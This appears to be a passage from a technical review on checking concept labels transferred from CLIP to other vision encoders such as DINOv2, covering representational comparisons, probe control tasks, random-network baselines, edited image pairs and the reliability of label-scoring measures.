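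Of the 86 models, DINOv2 and two CLIP-type families, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP, scored highest. A supervised Vision Transformer scored 23.6% and a SigLIP model of the same size scored 77.8%, although their ImageNet accuracies were nearly the same (76% and 75%). Training on stylised images, a common way to increase shape bias, hardly changed the score. The old contrast between networks that rely on texture and humans who perceive shape therefore describes current encoders poorly. A label that depends on how parts are arranged is probably safer to transfer between SigLIP 2 and DINOv2 than from either to an ordinary supervised transformer.

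There is less evidence on MAE. It is trained to predict missing pixels, which favours keeping information about colour, texture and lighting, whereas DINO's training makes its encoder less sensitive to these properties. It is reasonable to expect labels for them to work better in MAE than its low similarity scores suggest, but this needs testing for each label.

The concepts an encoder represents also vary by layer. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) found that CLIP mainly represents colours and simple patterns in its earlier layers, objects in its middle layers and whole scenes in its later layers. A colour label that fails in the final embedding may therefore still work at an earlier layer.

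A label can look correct whether a feature responds to texture or to shape. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) point out in *Beyond Semantics* that a sparse feature labelled "dog" may respond to the whole animal or only to fur. To tell which, they crop a picture twice, shifting the second crop by one patch, and compare where the feature is active in the area the crops share. If the activity stays on the same content, this suggests a local feature such as fur; if it moves, this suggests that the feature depends on the wider image. If the CLIP feature is local and its match in DINOv2 is global, copying the label "dog" will seem to work on photographs of dogs but may fail on a fur coat.

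### What class labels discard

Supervised training gives a network no reason to keep anything that doesn't help to predict its classes. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, tested this with two ResNet-18s trained to recognise bird species. For one network, they added a small pink square to 70% of the pictures of a single species, the common eider. For the other, they added it to half the pictures of every species, where it predicted nothing. They then compared the networks concept by concept:

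1. Cut the images of a class into patches and pass them through both networks.
2. Factor each network's activations into ten concepts, each with a strength for every patch.
3. Train a sparse linear regression to predict one network's concept strengths from the other network's activations.
4. Correlate the predicted strengths with the real ones.

The first network had a concept for the pink square. Predictions of this concept from the second network had a correlation of about zero, while two other concepts remained highly similar between the two networks. Training on class labels had evidently removed information about the square from the second network, at least in any form a linear map could use.

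Real concepts are rarely so unrelated to the classes. "Indoors" helps distinguish a sofa from a zebra, so an ImageNet classifier will probably keep some information about it. Partial loss is harder to notice than total loss. For example, the researchers tried to use a supervised Vision Transformer to predict a ResNet-50's concept for hands lifting a barbell. The prediction was too high for weight plates and too low for people near gym equipment. A transferred "lifting weights" label would probably have the same errors, and a quick look at gym photographs might not reveal them.

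Most concepts in their comparisons had a correlation above 0.6. For three pairs of supervised networks, they also found concepts that mattered to one network's decisions but that the other predicted only moderately or poorly. They found none between DINO and MAE, even though MAE is an outlier. They had first fine-tuned both encoders on bird species, which may have taught the two the same distinctions.

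### Finding groups that only one encoder has

The concept-by-concept method starts from each network's own concepts, so it can miss differences that don't fall neatly into one of them. In a follow-up, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Difference Explanations*, search for the differences directly. For every image, they rank all the others by distance in each encoder. If image j has rank a from image i in encoder A and rank b in encoder B, the difference is

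G = tanh(γ(a − b) / min(a, b))

where γ controls how quickly the value levels off. Dividing by the smaller rank emphasises close neighbours. Ranks of 1 and 101 give −100 inside the brackets before multiplying by γ, while ranks of 500 and 600 give only −0.2. The researchers then cluster the images to find groups that are close together in A but not in B, and display each group for a person to name.

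A test of the new method used two versions of a digit classifier, one 94% accurate and the other 98%. An established method that factors activations into concepts gave almost identical explanations for both, because it displayed the images with the highest activations, and both versions handled those well. The new method displayed groups of digits that the weaker version had wrongly placed together.

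An optional step in the method, especially useful for label transfer, is to fit a linear transformation of A that maximizes its CKA with B before comparing the encoders. This can remove differences that a linear map can correct, such as a stretched direction, so those that remain are more likely to involve concepts that one encoder lacks or doesn't represent linearly. After mapping DINOv2 to CLIP, one could similarly look for groups that are close together in CLIP but scattered in the mapped embeddings, and avoid transferring labels that describe them.

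## How to check a transferred label

Looking for groups of images that only CLIP keeps together can rule out some labels before transfer. The remaining labels still need individual tests, because a linear map gives every phrase a direction, even if the encoder doesn't represent the concept. The tests below run from the cheapest to the most demanding:

1. Score held-out images that people have annotated for the concept.
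2. Repeat the scoring with controls that should do badly, and with CLIP itself.
3. Examine images on which CLIP and the encoder disagree.
4. Change the concept in the encoder's representation and see whether later predictions change as the label implies.

The first two tests are enough for searching a photo collection, but all four are needed to support a claim about what the encoder represents or uses.

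### Annotated test images

The test images should not be ones used to fit the map or choose the phrase. Randomly chosen negatives make the test too easy. If most of the positives for "striped" are zebras and the negatives are lorries and kitchens, any direction that detects animals will score well.

Near-misses, such as checked shirts or plain horses in dry grass, are a much harder test. *From Activation to Specificity* (2026), a study of brain responses to pictures, describes a way to collect them that would also work here. A language model proposes concepts related to the target, the researchers look for images that contain the related concept but not the target, and a vision–language model checks both conditions. A person should recheck a sample, since the vision–language model also makes mistakes.

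Some near-misses should come from the same class as the positives. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared CLIP's average concept scores for images of one class with and without the concept. On datasets of birds and monuments, the two averages were almost identical, so CLIP apparently scored the concept by the image's class, whether or not the image showed it. A label fitted to CLIP's scores could have the same fault, which an AUROC over all classes would hide. For "striped", an AUROC for shirts alone would help reveal it.

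The tightest comparison is between an image and a copy edited to change one attribute. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) made such pairs from bird images with an image generator, for example changing a plain belly to a striped one while keeping the pose and background. They discarded failed edits by hand. To check a label for stripes, one can count how often its score rises when the edit adds stripes, which would happen about half the time for a useless label.

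The test should also include images unlike those used to fit the map, such as drawings or night photographs, with AUROC computed separately for them. Otherwise, a label meant for stripes could pass even if it tracks dry grass instead.

### Controls for the score

In an example with invented numbers, someone moves the label "striped" from CLIP to DINOv2 and tests it on 1,000 annotated images, 100 of which are striped.

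| Score | AUROC (invented) |
|---|---|
| Transferred label | 0.82 |
| Maps fitted on shuffled pairs, 95th percentile | 0.59 |
| Random directions in DINOv2, 95th percentile | 0.61 |
| Map from an untrained network | 0.68 |
| CLIP's own score | 0.90 |

Shuffling pairs each DINOv2 embedding with the CLIP embedding of a random image, so the map can't learn which features go together. Shuffled maps and random directions both score about 0.5 on average, because a direction and its opposite are equally likely. The spread of their scores is more useful, because if striped images differ from the rest in some obvious way, such as brightness, many random directions will separate them fairly well by chance.

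The untrained network has DINOv2's architecture but random weights, and its own map to CLIP is fitted on the same images. Stripes produce strong, repeated edges, and even random filters preserve some of that pattern. This control matters because popular scores do not always reflect the effect of training. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports this problem for sparse features and recommends comparing every result with a randomly initialized network.

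In the example, the label's AUROC is 0.82, which is 0.32 above chance. The untrained network reaches 0.68, or 0.18 above chance, so more than half of the label's margin over chance was available without any training. CLIP's AUROC is 0.90. The label keeps 80% of CLIP's margin when both are measured from chance, but only 64% when both are measured from the untrained network. DINOv2 has learned something that helps to detect stripes, but less than the comparison with chance suggests.

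These differences are less reliable when there are few positives. With 100 striped images among 1,000, a standard approximation gives the 0.14 gap between the label and the untrained network a 95% margin of error of about 0.08. With 20 among 200, the margin would be about 0.18, so the gap could easily be noise.

If CLIP also scores badly, the problem is probably the phrase or CLIP itself, not the map. Other encoders can still outscore CLIP, as some that Moayeri and colleagues tested did at naming colours. Sending related phrases through the same map also helps. If "checked" finds the striped images just as well as "striped" does, the direction probably represents patterned surfaces in general.

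### Control tasks for probes

A transferred label is equivalent to a probe trained on CLIP's scores, so controls designed for probes apply to it. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that predict parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. For their control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used the same assignment in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these assignments, so a probe has to recognize each word and memorize its assigned part of speech. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

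A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two were about equally accurate on the real task, but the network could have got most of its accuracy by memorizing words. Dropout, the most popular way to regularize such probes, didn't reliably improve selectivity. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced accuracy on the real task.

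For images, the counterpart of a word is a class. One can give every class in the fitting images a random score and train a linear regression to predict it from the encoder's embeddings. The regression will often predict the scores for new photographs of the same classes, because a good encoder separates the classes. If "striped" is no easier to predict than these random scores, the label may only identify classes that tend to have stripes. A label that detects stripes themselves should still work on classes absent from the fitting images, where the random scores can't be predicted.

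A second control needs no further training. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes on language models by shuffling the real labels among items from the same position in a chain of reasoning. For a transferred label, one can shuffle the test annotations within each class and recompute the AUROC. If the AUROC falls only from 0.82 to 0.80, the label mostly reflects which classes are often striped and carries very little information about which images within a class are striped.

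*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for rewarding memorization, because each word always gets the same random tag, whereas in real language "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a prompt-based probe learned the control task well enough to look unselective, although the paper's other experiments suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels can come only from the probe and not from the representation. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to test further, but it doesn't prove that the encoder lacks the concept.

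### From AUROC to flagged images

AUROC doesn't depend on how common a concept is, but the usefulness of a label does. Suppose a label detects 90% of the images that contain a concept and gives false alarms on 5% of the rest. If 100 images in a collection of 10,000 contain the concept, the label flags 90 of them and 495 of the other 9,900. Only about 15% of the 585 flagged images contain the concept.

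On a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives, about 95% of the same label's flags would be correct. At 1% prevalence, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.9% for half of its flags to be correct.

A detection rate of 90% with 5% false alarms is also much better than the label in the invented example achieves. If the scores of striped and other images are normally distributed with equal variance, those rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.98. Under the same assumption, detecting 90% of striped images at an AUROC of 0.82 would mean flagging about half of the others. At 1% prevalence, fewer than 2% of the flagged images would then be striped.

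Anyone who plans to flag images automatically should set the threshold on the collection itself and check a random sample of the flagged images by hand. If they will look only at the first 50 results of a search, they should instead measure what fraction of those are right, because it can be far higher than the fraction for all flagged images.

### Images on which CLIP and the encoder disagree

The map was trained to predict CLIP's scores, so agreement with CLIP on ordinary images is unsurprising. Images on which CLIP and the encoder disagree are more informative, but finding them requires a measurement of the encoder that doesn't depend on CLIP. For a unit or a sparse feature, this is its activation. For a direction, it can be the output of a linear classifier trained on the encoder's embeddings of a few hundred images that people have labelled.

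1. Rank a large set of new images by CLIP's score for the phrase and, separately, by the independent reading of the encoder.
2. Select images that rank high on one list and low on the other, with equal numbers of each kind.
3. Ask people to annotate them for the concept without showing them either score.
4. Check which of the two rankings the transferred label follows.

A label meant to describe an encoder should match how that encoder behaves, including its mistakes. Suppose the stripe classifier trained on DINOv2 also responds to checked cloth, while CLIP separates the two. A faithful label would also score checked cloth highly, and "striped or checked" would be a better name for it. If the transferred label gives checked cloth a low score, as CLIP does, the map has probably combined other DINOv2 features to reproduce CLIP's scores. The label may still pick out the right photographs, but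 it describes CLIP's version of the concept.

A unit's label is only a phrase, so its accuracy is judged by human annotations. If people don't see stripes in images that activate the unit but get a low CLIP score for "striped", that label is wrong or incomplete.

*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) shows what can go wrong without such images. In one experiment, a model had learned to ignore a feature or even to count it as evidence against the correct answer. But the feature tended to accompany the correct answer in the test images, and the model was usually right. CLIP's scores for the feature therefore correlated positively with the model's outputs, which made the model appear to rely on the feature. Images with the feature but a different correct answer would reveal the mistake.

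Images containing written words are another easy way to find disagreement between the encoders. Liu and colleagues found that CLIP tends to place images with the same text close together, so a plain shirt printed with the word "stripes" is a useful test image.

### Editing the concept

An encoder such as DINOv2 makes no predictions of its own, so the fourth test requires something that uses its output, such as a classifier. Stevens and colleagues describe a procedure for sparse features:

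1. Use the sparse autoencoder to split each patch embedding into features, and rebuild the embedding from them.
2. Record the remainder that the rebuilt embedding misses.
3. Suppress or strengthen the feature being tested and rebuild the embedding again.
4. Add the remainder back, then compare the downstream predictions with the original ones.

Adding the remainder back ensures that any change comes from the edit, not from the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction. In the demonstrations, suppressing the feature for "sand" or "grass" removed that element from a map of the scene's contents and left the others in place. Changing features for bird markings changed the predicted species.

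Testing a direction's label by editing embeddings requires more care, because the best direction for reading a concept isn't generally the right one for changing it. In the earlier example, an encoder's first number measured stripes plus grass and its second measured grass alone, so the direction for reading stripes was (1, −1). Moving an embedding by (1, −1) raises stripes by 2 but also lowers grass by 1, so either could cause a change in the predictions. Moving it by (1, 0) changes only stripes. One can estimate the direction for changing a concept from edited pairs, by averaging the change in each image's embedding after the edit.

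Anyone checking a label should first write down the result they expect. For example, weakening "striped" should change some predictions from zebra to horse and leave lorry predictions unchanged. Edits of the same size along random directions show how much predictions change regardless of the concept. A separate probe can check whether the concept is gone. In Canizales and colleagues' experiments, much of the concept often remained.

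For a linear classifier on the final embedding, moving an embedding by d changes the score of a class with weight vector v by exactly d · v. The test therefore shows whether the classifier uses the direction, but not whether the encoder does. Testing the encoder requires editing an earlier layer and then running the remaining layers.

### Scoring unit labels with generated images

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) avoids the expense of collecting annotated images for thousands of units by using generated images instead. It gives a unit's label to a text-to-image model, records the unit's activations on the generated images, and compares them with the unit's activations on ordinary photographs. One score is the AUROC for telling the generated images from the photographs. The other, the mean activation difference, is the difference between the two average activations divided by the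 standard deviation of the activations on the photographs.

The method was first tested on output units whose correct labels are known, taken from four ImageNet classifiers. The average AUROC was 0.98–0.99 for correct labels and 0.44–0.49 for random ones. The method was then used to score three labelling methods on several networks, with 50 units near the end of each. For DINO, labels from CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.95, those from INVERT, which picks labels from an annotated dataset, averaged 0.73, and those from MILAN, which writes free descriptions, averaged 0.59. The ranking was different for a supervised Vision Transformer, where INVERT reached 0.89 and CLIP-Dissect 0.78.

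MILAN's labels were often vague phrases such as "white areas", which are difficult to draw, so the image generator may explain part of its low score. Scores also fell for earlier layers of a ResNet-18, where units respond to simple patterns that are hard to put into words. The same procedure would work for a transferred label on a direction, using the label's score instead of the activation. It would be a convenient first filter, but ordinary photographs are easy negatives, so a label that does well would still need a test on near-misses.

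### Which scores notice a wrong label

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested the scoring measures themselves. For units with a good label, they corrupted the concept annotations in two ways. In the missing labels test, they removed the annotation from a random half of the images that had it, as if the label were too specific. In the extra labels test, they added the annotation to random images until twice as many images had it, as if the label were too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both tests.

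The table shows how often each measure did so, averaged over several vision and language settings. The last column gives a score for how well each measure ranked correct labels above incorrect ones for units with a known function, where 1 is perfect.

| Measure | Lower score with labels missing | Lower score with extra labels | Ranking of known labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of top images that show the concept | 98.7% | 0% | 0.67 |
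| AUROC, as used by CoSy | 52.8% | 100.0% | 0.76 |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.70 |
| Correlation on top and random images | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |
| F1 score | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Correlation on all images | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |

Of 18 measures, only five passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score, intersection over union, and one form of the area under the precision–recall curve. Most failures came from rare concepts. Suppose a unit is active on exactly the 100 zebra photographs in a collection of 10,000, and someone labels it "zebra facing left", which is true of 50. The AUROC is 0.997, because the other 50 zebras are a tiny share of the 9,950 negatives. The F1 score is 0.67, because it also counts the activating images that the label misses.

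AUROC is therefore not enough for the first step of the protocol. It measures how well the label ranks images, but correlation or F1, computed on images with a realistic share of positives, is better for checking whether the label is too narrow.

In the most common human evaluation, the first row of the table, people see the images that activate a unit most and decide whether the label fits. This can't detect a label that is too broad. If a unit responds only to cats and dogs, every top image shows an animal, so people will accept the label "animal" even though the unit doesn't respond to bears or flamingos. Kopf and colleagues add that the top images are an extreme of the unit's behaviour and may not represent the rest. This is how the DINOv2 feature that responded to Brazilian pictures could turn out to respond more strongly to lamps, since each set of pictures supported a different name.

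It helps to show raters images from several levels of activation. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) did this for CLIP with both trained and random autoencoders. Some trained features were clearer than the random ones, but many were ambiguous. Oikarinen and colleagues instead suggest using human ratings to catch labels that are too narrow and generated images to catch those that are too broad, then combining the two results into an F1 score.

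### Evaluations of DINOv2 features

Two evaluations from 2026 included an encoder trained without text. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised Vision Transformer. A language model read captions of image patches, proposed a name for each feature, then used that name to predict the feature's activation on other patches. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

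For DINOv2, the average score ranged from 0.06 to 0.43 across three types of autoencoder and three datasets, even though the autoencoders reconstructed at least 91% of the variation in its embeddings. Shuffling the captions in one DINOv2 setting lowered the score from 0.35 to −0.01, so the names carried information. But the score didn't correlate strongly with any other common measure of interpretability, and an autoencoder chosen by one measure may do poorly on another.

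The score has its own weaknesses. Half of its test images are the feature's top images and half are random, and Oikarinen and colleagues found that this kind of sampling often fails to catch labels that are too broad. The check against human judgement involved only 16 people and two features. The correlation between people's scores and the language model's was 0.62, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.87.

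Klotz and colleagues matched sparse features of CLIP and DINOv2 to human-annotated attributes, without using language models. They allowed up to three features per attribute because one attribute may be split across several features. They then used their edited pairs to check whether the matched features switched on when an edit added the attribute and off when an edit removed it.

In a comparison using CLIP, this score fell almost to zero for an untrained autoencoder and for random activations. A popular measure of whether each feature has a single meaning barely changed, and another measure rated the untrained autoencoder above the trained ones. Features that matched the annotations well didn't always respond correctly to edits. For one type of autoencoder, larger sets of features matched the bird attributes better but responded to the edits much worse. On edits that removed objects from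 everyday scenes, the scores for matching annotations and responding to edits were almost unrelated. Even a label chosen with human annotations should therefore be tested on edited images before anyone relies on it.

### CLIP as labeller and judge

Some evaluations use CLIP both to choose a label and to score it. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) names units with CLIP-Dissect, then averages the same CLIP-based match scores to measure interpretability. For example, CLIP might not distinguish striped shirts from checked ones. If the transferred label "striped shirt" then flagged 60 striped shirts and 40 checked ones, scoring with CLIP would count all 100 as matches, whereas people would accept only 60. Testing more images wouldn't reveal the error, because CLIP's scores would contain the same error as the label.

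*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) calls CLIP a reliable stand-in for people when judging whether a group of images belongs together. That is a more modest use of CLIP. The paper also tests its concepts against human annotations, which is the test that matters for a label that came from CLIP.

Replacing CLIP with an image generator reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Stable Diffusion XL, the generator that Kopf and colleagues mainly used, encodes its prompts with CLIP-type text encoders, so it may fail on the same phrases that CLIP does. Circularity can also arise without CLIP. INVERT chooses labels by AUROC, and Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour it when AUROC is also the evaluation score. *LINE* (2026) generates images while searching for a label, then evaluates the label with CoSy, which also uses generated images.

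A different vision–language model can check a transferred label better than the CLIP model that supplied it, but the two may have learned from similar captions and so make the same mistakes. Comparing the second model's answers with human annotations on even 100 images will show whether it is reliable for that concept.

### When to withhold a label

How strict to be depends on the use. For searching photographs, a label is worth keeping if it clearly beats the untrained network and enough of its first results are right. For explaining an encoder or a classifier, any of these results is a good reason to withhold it:

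- The margin of error on the gap between the label and the untrained network includes zero.
- The label separates classes but not images within a class, and its name refers to something that varies within classes.
- On images where CLIP and the encoder disagree, the label follows CLIP.
- Editing the concept changes predictions no more than random edits do, and the explanation says that the classifier uses the concept.

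Large sets of labels need a stricter threshold. If someone tests 1,000 useless labels at the 5% level, about 50 will pass by chance, and choosing the best-looking labels makes the problem worse. Retesting those 50 on new images removes most of them. It also helps to fix the rules before seeing any scores, as *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* did for its four hypotheses.

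When a label fails, a more accurate one can sometimes pass the same tests. If "striped" works on clothing but not on animals, "striped clothing" may pass. If no label passes, it is better to leave the unit or direction unnamed and show a range of the images that activate it, because a wrong name is likely to discourage people from looking at those images.
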